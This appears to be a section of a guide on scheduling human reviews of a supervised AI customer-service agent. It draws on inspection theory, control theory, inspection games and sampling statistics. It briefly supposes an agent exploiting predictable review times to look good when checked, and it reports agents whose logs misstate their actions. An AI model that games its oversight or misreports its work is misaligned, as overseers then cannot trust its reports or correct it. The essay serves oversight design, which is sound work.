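On the growing schedule from the theory of batched bandits, the service desk's supervisor goes more than a year at a time without reviewing the agent. That may suit learning, but a supervisor who wants to prevent harm has to consider how it would develop between reviews. Harm may build up until someone finds it, happen all at once, or give some warning first. Engineers who inspect machines have models for all three cases, and the models lead to very different schedules.

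### Harm that builds up until someone finds it

Suppose that about once every 100 days, the desk's agent starts quoting prices for paid repairs from an outdated list. The company then loses $2,000 a day until a reviewer notices. Each review costs $100.

*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known model of this trade-off, which it credits to Barlow and colleagues. A machine fails at a random time, and only an inspection can reveal the failure. Each inspection is instant and perfect and costs a fixed sum, while an undetected failure costs a fixed sum per unit of time.

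Let c be the cost of a review, λ the average number of faults per day, h the damage a fault does per day and τ the review interval in days. Reviews then cost c/τ a day. A fault is about equally likely to begin at any moment between two reviews, so it lasts τ/2 days on average before someone finds it, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. The average total per day is therefore about

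c/τ + λhτ/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest when c/τ² = λh/2, which gives

τ = √(2c / (λh)).

For the price list, this is √(200/20), or about 3.2 days.

| Review interval | Reviews, per day | Damage, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 3 days | $33 | $30 | $63 |
| 7 days | $14 | $70 | $84 |
| 30 days | $3 | $300 | $303 |

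The supervisor needs only rough estimates of λ and h, because the interval depends on their square roots and the total cost changes slowly near its minimum. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. If the fault happened ten times as often as the supervisor believed, the chosen interval would be 3.2 times as long as the best one and the total cost 74% higher than necessary. When nobody can estimate the probability of failure, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule that minimizes the worst-case cost.

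The formula assumes that faults are equally likely at all times. If they aren't, Kaio and Osaki's approximate method sets the number of reviews per day at time t to

√(h × r(t) / (2c)),

where r(t) is the current failure rate of a system that hasn't failed yet. If the price list is four times as likely to go wrong in the week after an update, the supervisor should review twice as often that week. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, a new machine rarely fails but the failure rate rises with age. The best schedule puts the first inspection at about 123 units of time, the second 77 units later and the third 70 units after that. The approximate method costs less than half a percent more.

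Systems that wear out therefore need increasingly frequent reviews, whereas a learner in a stable world can be reviewed less often over time. An agent whose instructions slowly go out of date also needs increasingly frequent reviews, even if it learned long ago which option works best.

### Sudden harm without warning

Now suppose the damage happens all at once, as when the agent sends a customer's record to a stranger. If this happens once in 100 days on average, the company can expect ten leaks in 1,000 days, whether the supervisor reviews the agent's work every hour or every month. If each leak costs H, the total cost per day is c/τ + λH. More frequent reviews raise the first term and leave the second unchanged.

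Reviews can reduce this harm only if the supervisor changes the agent's policy or what the agent may do. Option J from the earlier example leaks a customer's record in 1% of uses. If the agent uses J 100 times a day and the supervisor bans it at the first review after a leak, the company can expect seven leaks before the ban with weekly reviews, about 1.6 with daily reviews and one with constant review.

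To do better, the supervisor has to act before the first leak. Staff could check the email addresses before letting the agent use J. They could also limit J to one use a day, which would cut the rate of leaks by a factor of 100 on any review schedule.

### Harm that gives a warning

Many failures are preceded by warning signs. In a delay time model, a machine runs normally until a defect appears that an inspector could recognize, and some time later the defect causes a failure. The time between the two is the delay time, or warning lead time, and an inspection during it can prevent the failure. Christer and Waller (1984) applied such a model to industrial plants in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* traces the idea to Christer's 1976 work on building maintenance.

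Suppose the desk's agent sometimes attaches the wrong customer's record to a repair order, and the workshop prints and posts that record two days later. A reviewer who sees the order before then can stop the letter, but nobody can recall it once it has reached a stranger.

If reviews are at most two days apart, at least one falls within two days after each mistake, so a perfect reviewer catches every mistake. If they are further apart, the reviewer catches only the mistakes that the agent makes in the last two days before a review. With lead time w and review interval τ, that share is w/τ, so weekly reviews catch 2/7 of mistakes, or 29%.

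This is a special case of a formula in Wang's chapter. If defects appear at rate λ, the expected number of failures between two perfect inspections is

λ × ∫₀^τ F(t) dt,

where F(t) is the probability that the warning lasts no longer than t. With a fixed lead time, F is 0 up to w and 1 afterwards, so the result is λ(τ − w) for any interval longer than w. With no warning at all, F is always 1 and the formula gives λτ failures per interval, or λ a day, however often the supervisor reviews.

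Real warnings vary in length. The last column of the table is for the case where their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two days, so many are much shorter than two days.

| Review interval | Caught if every warning lasts two days | Caught if warnings average two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 79% |
| 2 days | 100% | 63% |
| 3 days | 67% | 52% |
| 7 days | 29% | 28% |
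| 30 days | 7% | 7% |

With these variable warnings, the supervisor would have to review about once an hour to catch 99% of the mistakes. When a single failure is unacceptable, the shortest possible warning is therefore a better guide to how often to review than the average lead time.

The supervisor also needs time to respond. If it takes a day to reach someone at the workshop, only one day of the two-day warning is usable. Reviews then have to be daily to catch everything, and weekly reviews catch only 14%.

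How much warning there is depends on who is looking and at what. Wang gives the example of a car exhaust whose support bracket is rusting through. The driver gets practically no warning, because drivers don't normally look under their cars, but a mechanic could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. On the service desk, a supervisor who reads only complaints learns of a misdirected letter after it has arrived. One who compares the names on repair orders has two days. Since the share caught depends on w/τ, finding a sign that appears twice as early helps as much as doubling the number of reviews. (This assumes that the reviewer never overlooks the sign.)

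The costs also work out differently from those of the outdated price list. Suppose a misdirected letter costs the company $50,000 and would happen once in 100 days, for an average loss of $500 a day. Suppose also that every warning lasts two days and each review costs $100. Reviewing every two days then costs $50 a day and prevents the whole loss. Reviewing weekly costs $14 a day but leaves $357 of the daily loss. An interval shorter than two days costs more without preventing more, and a longer one adds more in losses than it saves on reviews. The only other sensible choice is not to review for this purpose, which would be cheaper if a review cost more than $1,000.

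### The permitted action set

Some problems come with too little warning for a supervisor to catch them in time, even with the most frequent reviews the supervisor could manage. In those cases, the supervisor can limit the permitted action set, meaning the actions the agent may take on its own until the next review.

US meat production has an extreme version of this rule, in which the permitted action set is empty when the inspector is absent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions that nobody in the US may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present.

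Companies can draw finer distinctions for AI agents. Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. The evaluators would examine, among other things, the rules that allow an agent's action, block it or require confirmation, and the records of how staff request and approve wider permissions. On the service desk, the agent might send help articles freely, need confirmation for a cash refund and have no access to full account records.

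How often to review an agent and what it may do between reviews depend on each other. An agent that can only send help articles may be safe to leave for a month, but one that can make refunds of any size may not be safe to leave for an hour.

### How far the agent can get before the next review

Control engineers face a precise version of this problem. A digital controller for a car or a spacecraft measures the vehicle's state at intervals and, in a common design, holds its command constant between measurements. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that a control rule that is safe when updated continuously may be unsafe when updated at intervals. In the simulations in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023), slow sampling led to safety violations that fast enough sampling avoided.

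Breeden and colleagues limit how far the system can move between measurements. Let v be the greatest speed at which its state can change, whatever command the controller gives. After a time τ, the system is at most v × τ from where it was at the last measurement. If it was then a distance m from the edge of the safe region, it can't get out before the next measurement as long as

τ ≤ m / v.

For a supervised agent, the recoverable region contains all the situations that the supervisor can still put right, and the margin m is the distance to its edge. The limit on how long the supervisor can stay away holds even if the agent makes the worst possible choices, because v is the fastest speed toward the edge that any permitted action allows. Removing the fastest-acting options from the permitted set lowers v and lets the supervisor stay away longer.

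Suppose the company would go bankrupt if it lost more than $40,000 in wrong credits. The agent may credit up to $20 per request and handles 1,000 requests a day, so it can give away at most $20,000 a day. The supervisor must therefore review its work at least every two days. To make weekly reviews safe, the company would have to lower the limit to $5.71 per request.

This calculation has to use the greatest possible speed. If a fault gave every customer the maximum credit, the agent would use up the $40,000 margin in two days, so a review interval of 20 days, based on its normal $2,000 in credits a day, would be too long.

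A cap on total spending gives the agent more freedom than a low limit per request. With a cap of $40,000 until the next review, the agent can give $20 to any customer who needs it, up to 2,000 times. The supervisor should renew the cap only after checking the accounts. A missed review then leaves some customers without credits, but the agent can't spend more than $40,000. If the cap instead resets automatically every Monday, a supervisor who misses two reviews has allowed the agent to spend $120,000. Software outside the agent's control has to enforce the cap, and copies of the agent that run at the same time have to share it.

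Breeden and colleagues' safety conditions can also keep the system out of a strip just inside the edge of the safe region, and for some of the conditions the strip's width grows in proportion to the interval. If the estimate of how far the system could move is too crude, the strip becomes so wide that the system can't do its job. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, an older method failed in cases where their less cautious conditions succeeded.

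One of their improvements is to use the greatest speed the system could reach from its present state, instead of the greatest speed it could reach from any state. The desk can do the same. If the company based its schedule on a record day with 3,000 requests, it would need a review every 16 hours all year. But if it can tell beforehand that the next few days will bring no more than 1,000 requests each, it can still safely wait two days between reviews.

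### Letting the present state set the next review

A fixed interval has to be short enough for the most dangerous situation the supervisor expects, so most of the time it is shorter than necessary. Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, let the system's present state determine the time of the next check:

1. The controller measures the state and chooses a command.
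2. It calculates a "safe period", during which that command can't take the system out of the safe region. If there are several safety constraints, it uses the shortest of their safe periods.
3. It also calculates how long the command will keep the system on course for its target.
4. It schedules the next measurement for the end of the shorter period and holds the command until then.

In event-based control, by contrast, the controller updates its command when some event occurs, so something usually has to watch for that event. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) uses self-triggered checks for a controller that learns while it runs, and mentions the same advantage, that nobody has to monitor the system continuously. *Passage times of perturbed subordinators with application to reliability* (2012) has a similar rule for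 maintenance, in which the wear on a component determines the time to the next inspection and more wear never leads to a longer wait.

On the service desk, the margin shrinks when the agent gives wrong credits that the company can't recover. The table shows when the next review is due for the company that can absorb $40,000.

| Loss so far | Margin left | Next review, at up to $20 per request | Limit per request that makes a week safe |
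|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40,000 | after 2 days | $5.71 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | after 1 day | $2.86 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | after 12 hours | $1.43 |

After each review, the supervisor can schedule the next one sooner or let the agent do less in the meantime. A supervisor who can't return within 12 hours has to lower the limit or the cap before leaving. The supervisor should treat any credit as lost until someone has checked it, because the calculation is safe only if the true margin is at least as large as the assumed one.

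Dividing the margin by today's speed gives too long a time between reviews if the harm can accelerate. Yang and colleagues allow for this with a bound that grows exponentially with time. Suppose the agent could start extra copies of itself, so that its possible spending began at a rate of $20,000 a day and doubled every day. It could then use up the $40,000 in about 30 hours instead of 48. A supervisor can avoid that calculation by removing the ability to start copies from the permitted set.

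The safe period is also only an upper limit. The price list alone would justify a review only every 3.2 days, but if the desk's supervisor is also worried about the misdirected letters and the credits, each of those requires one every two days.

### Actions that staff can reverse

An action uses up no margin if staff can still reverse it completely after the next review. Suppose the company's bank can recall a refund for three days. A supervisor who reviews daily sees every refund in time, but one who reviews weekly can recall only 3/7 of them, or 43%, if the agent makes them evenly through the week. The formula is the same as for warnings because the recall period also limits how long the reviewer has to act.

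A company can also create such a window. It could hold every email that contains an account record until the evening review, which would leave several hours to catch a leak before it happened. At the rate Anthropic found in its sample of agents' tool use, about eight of the desk's 1,000 daily actions would appear irreversible. A supervisor could read all eight each evening and leave the other 992 to the agent. The affected customers would have to wait, so this works only for requests that are not urgent.

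Actions that are reversible one at a time may not be reversible in bulk. If correcting one wrong credit takes five minutes, correcting a full day's 1,000 credits takes 83 hours. The permitted action set should therefore limit both which actions the agent takes between reviews and how many.

### Releasing a new action in stages

When nobody knows whether a new action is safe, the supervisor can permit a few uses and allow more after each review that finds no problem. Suppose the company wants to use option J for all 1,000 requests a day, without knowing that each use has a 1% chance of causing a leak. If the agent immediately uses J for every request, it will cause ten leaks on average before the first evening review.

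The supervisor could instead stage the release, allowing ten uses on the first day and doubling the number each day until a leak occurs. The company can then expect about 1.5 leaks before the supervisor bans J. If J were harmless, it would reach full use on the eighth day.

The method is much weaker against rare disasters. After six days without a leak, the agent has used J 630 times, which is enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only a leak risk above about 0.5% per use. At full use, a 0.5% risk would still mean five leaks a day. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million uses without a leak, three times as many actions as the agent takes in its 1,000 days.

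The evidence from a staged release also applies only to the system that staff tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on events that would trigger a new assessment of an AI company, such as a large gain in a model's capabilities, access to more tools, changes to agents' permissions or the failure of a safety control. On the service desk, a new model or tool would be a good reason to go back to ten uses a day.

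Such triggers don't replace a regular schedule. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on the company to report that a trigger has occurred, and that some triggers, such as a serious incident, come only after the harm. They recommend that evaluators be present continuously where possible. Where it isn't, they recommend periodic assessments, with extra ones after important changes, because companies often change their models, tools and monitoring between visits.

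### Fixed or random review times

The faults discussed so far are accidents that occur regardless of the review timetable, but some people may exploit the timetable. If customers discover that nobody checks credits until six in the evening, dishonest ones can claim in the morning and spend the money by noon. An agent could also exploit the time between reviews if its training rewarded it for looking good at reviews and it could tell when they were due.

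Inspection games model this situation mathematically. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on Dresher's classic game. An inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the other party can break the rules in at most one period and can count the inspections so far. While some inspections remain, but not enough for every period, both sides choose at random, the inspector whether to inspect and the other party whether to break the rules.

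With any predictable review schedule, the other party would know when it could commit a violation undetected. Suppose a violation leaves traces for only one day. A supervisor who always comes on Monday will never find a violation from Tuesday. Picking a random day each week gives the supervisor a one in seven chance of finding it, whichever day it happens.

*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) tested this in a field experiment with vendors who sold hake illegally. Inspectors varied how often they visited each market and whether their schedule was predictable. Where visits were both frequent and predictable, vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination, because frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the schedule. A supervisor who reviews more often but always at the same hour may therefore make evasion easier.

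When faults are accidents, random review times work less well than evenly spaced ones. If a review is equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one took place, a fault goes unnoticed for one average interval, twice as long as with evenly spaced reviews. For the outdated price list, the lowest possible total cost rises from $63 to $89 a day. For misdirected letters with two days' warning, random reviews that average one a day catch only 86% of mistakes, because some gaps last longer than two days.

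One compromise is to hold a review every day at a random hour. Consecutive reviews are then never more than two days apart, so the supervisor still catches all the letters, and an accidental fault lasts 14 hours on average instead of 12. But anyone who notices the day's review knows there won't be another before midnight.

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) analyse how a regulator should combine random inspections with inspections on fixed dates. In their model, a firm's effort affects its product's quality for some time, and only an inspection reveals that quality. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are best, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, inspections should come at random, with a constant probability per unit of time, so that a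 firm that has just passed one can't relax.

When both aims matter, the best policy begins with a fixed period without inspections, a "holiday", after each inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times. The holiday would be risky on the service desk if a dishonest customer could do lasting damage within a few hours of a review.

Random timing isn't always best, even when the party being inspected has a reason to break the rules. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an agent who can report its own violations. In the best arrangement they find for the supervisor, inspections come at regular intervals and stop during periods when the agent is reporting violations.

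Charnock and colleagues consider unannounced visits to AI companies a useful addition to scheduled ones, since a company that knows the date can tidy its documents or influence how its staff behave. They warn that such visits are hard to organize, because a company may need time to vet the evaluators and arrange secure access. A service desk's supervisor already has access to the logs, so they can make an unannounced check at any hour, in addition to the evening review.

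## What a reviewer can find out in one sitting

All the schedules so far assume that an evening review shows the supervisor how each of the day's 1,000 requests turned out. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take a full working day. A supervisor with 25 minutes can check 50 and has to infer from them how the other 950 turned out.

### Fifty actions out of a thousand

Suppose the service desk's agent makes one serious mistake a day, such as sending a customer's record to a stranger. If the supervisor checks 50 of the day's 1,000 actions at random, the chance of finding that mistake is 5%. With a new sample every evening, the supervisor takes 20 days on average to find one, and by then the agent has made about 20. The chance of finding none in a month is 21%. To have a 95% chance of finding each mistake on the day it happens, the supervisor would have to check 950 actions a day, which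 takes almost eight hours.

A reviewer who reads a sample is much more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If the agent mishandles 5% of its requests, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one mishandled request.

Now suppose all 50 actions turn out to be fine. If each action has the same independent probability p of being faulty, the chance of a clean sample of n actions is

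(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If each check independently has a small probability p of finding a fault, the probability that n checks are all clean is about e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. After n clean checks, the supervisor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean checks | Evenings at 50 a day | Fault rate is below about | Faulty actions a day this still allows |
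|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6% | 60 |
| 300 | 6 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.1% | 1 |

The precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of the day's work they cover. If the desk grew to 10,000 requests a day, 50 clean checks would still put the rate below 6%, but almost 600 actions a day could be faulty.

As with a staged release, the count restarts if the company installs a new model. The sample also has to be random, because a reviewer who always reads the first 50 requests of the morning learns only about morning requests.

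### How many faults reviewers overlook

The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault in the sample. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people do. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

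Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate reflects these particular defects as much as the reviewers.

Most participants did look further than the automatic check. The table shows how far they got.

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
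| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.) The largest loss comes between the first two steps. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't expose the error, so a participant had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, which should total zero.

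Reviewers' confidence didn't indicate whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. The difference doesn't prove that slower checking works better, since reviewers who found a defect also needed time to fix it.

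Feedback may help reviewers fix more defects. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though by then they had also had more practice. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Still, it is worrying for a supervisor who rarely sees a fault, and on the service desk hundreds of correct actions may separate one fault from the next.

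*Looks Fine to Me* used planted defects. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted the errors that arose in three real experiments, where one person worked with a team of AI agents. That person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. A person working alone might find more, because other agents on the team were also catching errors. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

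If a reviewer recognizes a fault with probability s, the upper limit on the fault rate after n clean checks rises from 3/n to about 3/(ns). At the 39% recognition rate, a reviewer who finds no faults in a sample of 50 can conclude only that fewer than about 15% of actions are faulty. The supervisor would discover the daily leak after 51 days on average instead of 20.

The number of faults a reviewer finds in one sitting is proportional to the number of actions checked times the chance of recognizing each fault. A reviewer who spends half as long on each action can check twice as many, but finds fewer faults in total if the chance of recognizing each one falls by more than half.

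Time pressure can also make the errors people make by relying on AI more serious, even if it doesn't make them more common. Rosbach and colleagues found this in a 2024 computational pathology study, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026). Jarmak also cites a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, who relied less on wrong AI advice when the software forced them to think for themselves, for example by making them answer before they saw the AI's answer. Participants liked the most effective versions least. On the service desk, the supervisor could write down the right reply to a customer before reading the one the agent sent.

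### Reading a summary instead of the record

A summary of each action could let the supervisor cover more of the day. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how summaries affect accuracy. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a log of its steps.

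In the first study, participants worked with the agent and its ordinary log. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent guessed the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished work, as an evening reviewer does. They recognized 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart summarized the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right website, but not that it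 read the wrong price there.

The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that combined the log with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with each format, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
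| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display made them faster, and more confident when they were wrong. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in the number of errors caught.

The researchers wrote these summaries by hand from the agent's own log. If the agent had wrongly logged that it met a requirement, the summary repeated the error. Summaries that an agent writes about its own work would have at least the same weakness. In one attempt from the first study, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained two. Such mismatches may be common. In a small preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent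 error was describing one action and carrying out another.

The service desk's supervisor should compare the agent's account with records the agent didn't write, such as the mail server's list of sent messages. Those records would show a message to the wrong address even if the agent's summary described it as a reply to the customer.

Reading the whole record is slow. Participants in the third study took nearly four minutes per answer, and at that rate a sample of 50 would take more than three hours. Better software can shorten the search. In a test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) found that a new log viewer saved 59 seconds on questions about how an agent had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about the files it had produced.

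The evidence a reviewer needs often appears well before the visible failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of the failed runs it examined contained earlier information that contradicted the error, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer who read the record in time could therefore have found an ignored warning in about 63% of all the failures. But *When Should Users Check?* reports that users typically look at the final result first and then go through the steps from the beginning. Some overlooked the original mistake because they saw the agent carry on and expected it to correct itself.

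Even careful readers disagree about what counts as a mistake. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked errors in long agent runs and had to give a specific reason for each. Their agreement was 0.538, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two supervisors could therefore report different fault rates for the same day's work.

### Random samples and flagged actions

The supervisor can read the actions that a monitor flags as suspicious instead of choosing actions at random. The monitor may be a simple rule, such as "any email to an address that isn't in the customer's file", or another AI model.

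Suppose five of the day's 1,000 actions are faulty, and the monitor flags 60% of faulty actions and 5% of sound ones. The supervisor then has about 53 flagged actions to read, three of which are faulty. A random sample of the same size would contain about a quarter of a fault on average, so the supervisor finds more than ten times as many faults by reading the flagged actions.

However, reading flags can't reveal a kind of fault that the monitor doesn't detect. If nobody designed the monitor to detect misdirected records, the supervisor can read every flag for 1,000 days without finding a misdirected record. A random sample of 50 actions has a 5% chance of including any given action, whatever is wrong with it.

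Jarmak recommends reading flagged cases to estimate the rate of false alarms and sampling unflagged ones to estimate how much the monitor misses. On the service desk, the supervisor might also read a sample of 20 unflagged actions each evening. If the samples contained no faults for 30 evenings, the rule of three would put the rate of missed faults below 0.5%, which could still mean nearly five missed faults a day.

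When faults are rare, most flags are false even if the monitor is good. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the desk's monitor would raise about ten false alarms a day, or 10,000 over the period. If the agent makes one serious mistake a day and the monitor always catches it, ten flags out of eleven are still false.

Reviewing flagged cases can still be a better use of people's time than looking briefly at everything. Jarmak reports a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending people selected cases, instead of every case, raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment tested whether overseers could detect agents hiding misbehavior, which may be quite different from finding honest mistakes on a service desk.

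AI monitors also overlook a lot. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models as monitors. In one test, the monitors had to pick out decisions that the user should verify from 100 real programming sessions. The researchers took the right answers from what users said later in each session, which the monitors couldn't see. A method that organized the evidence for the monitors improved most of the scores, but even with it, no monitor scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures.

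### Testing the same numbers again and again

Reviews also inform decisions about what the agent may do next. Suppose the company is considering letting the agent decide refund claims on its own. Staff decide 90% of these claims correctly. Each week, an auditor checks 200 staff decisions and 200 recommendations from the agent, and adds the results to those of earlier weeks. The company will give permission as soon as the agent does significantly better than staff.

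A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. If the agent is exactly as good as staff and the company tests all the data so far at the end of each week, the chance of at least one false alarm over five weeks rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% chance with five separate experiments because each week's test includes all the earlier data, so the five results tend to agree.

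| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

If the company kept testing forever, a false alarm would be certain. Half of false alarms make the agent look better than staff, and the rest make it look worse. With five weekly tests, the agent has about a 7% chance of getting a permission it hasn't earned, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

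A rule that counts clean checks can have the same flaw. Suppose the company permits a new action after 300 clean checks in a row, taking this to show that the fault rate is below 1%. An agent with a fault rate of exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the supervisor restarts the count after every fault, the agent will eventually pass, after about 1,940 checks on average, or 39 evenings at 50 checks a day.

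The company can prevent this by requiring more clean checks at each new attempt. If it requires about 370 at the first attempt and 70 more each time after that, an agent with a 1% fault rate has half the chance of passing at each attempt that it had at the one before. Its total chance of ever passing stays below 5%.

### When good reviews should widen permissions

Statisticians who run clinical trials also want to look at results early so they can stop a trial once a drug clearly works. They use stricter thresholds that keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% across all planned looks.

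The Pocock boundary sets the same threshold at every look. With five looks, the observed difference must be at least 2.41 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single test. The standard error measures how much the observed difference typically differs from the true one by chance. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate, requiring 4.56 standard errors at the first of five looks, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

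Both boundaries require the company to decide beforehand how many looks there will be, but a confidence sequence doesn't. It gives a range for the true difference after every observation, with at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain it. The supervisor can therefore look whenever they like and stop once the results are clear, though the ranges are wider as a result.

The table shows how many percentage points ahead of staff the agent would have to be before the company let it decide refunds. The confidence sequence is a common version set to be narrowest around week 5.

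| Week | Ordinary test, repeated | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Under the Pocock boundary, an outstanding agent could get permission after a single week. O'Brien–Fleming rules this out because the agent would have to beat staff by more than ten points, which is impossible when staff are right 90% of the time. By week 5, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold is barely higher than that of a single test. This boundary suits permissions that could do serious damage, where one good week shouldn't be enough. The confidence sequence suits a supervisor who reviews at irregular times, but it needs about 2.4 times as many cases as a single test to reach the same precision.

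Withdrawing a permission calls for a much lower threshold. If the company stops the agent from issuing refunds because of a false alarm, staff have to decide claims by hand for a few days. Waiting for a statistically significant result while the agent pays out wrong refunds could cost far more.

None of these tests can rule out a rare disaster. If the agent would pay a fraudster a very large sum once in 10,000 claims, the auditor would probably not see a case in five weeks, which cover only 1,000 recommendations. The company therefore still needs to limit the size of refunds.

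A reviewer also learns little about one kind of action from evidence about another. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without carrying evidence over from one class to the next. On the service desk, a good record with help articles wouldn't count towards permission to make refunds.

A model's scores on general tests are a poor substitute for such a record. One popular measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that this is not how long an agent can safely work unattended. A 50% success rate is far too low for many uses, and the test tasks are cleaner than real work. They recommend letting an agent do more only where evidence shows that people can detect its failures and recover from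 them safely.

### Reviews and checkpoints in current practice

Companies already combine several kinds of oversight. Besides batch review, the Singapore companion report lists approval at fixed checkpoints, monitoring during the run and AI-assisted oversight. It also supports relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, a kind of decision that repeated testing can distort.

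Checkpoints usually come before particular kinds of action rather than at set times. Magentic-UI asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Agents can also ask for help without a fixed checkpoint. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, discussed in the companion report, the agent checked in with users more often on complex tasks.

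Jarmak describes a daily review for a group of coding agents. The agents continue routine work on their own and record the decisions that need a person, which Jarmak reviews the next morning. Each entry must give the outcome at stake, a question that Jarmak can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide alone. Jarmak hasn't measured whether this saves time or lets more defects through.

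On the service desk, a record like this would let the supervisor spend the first few minutes of the evening on the agent's questions and the rest on a random sample. The sample is still necessary because the agent asks only about problems it has noticed.

The company also has to decide what the agent does while a question waits for review. If the agent pays a disputed refund before the review, the supervisor's refusal comes too late. If it stops all work until then, hundreds of other customers wait for no reason. Jarmak recommends specifying what pauses and which later actions the pause rules out. The agent could hold the disputed payment and anything that depends on it while it keeps helping other customers.
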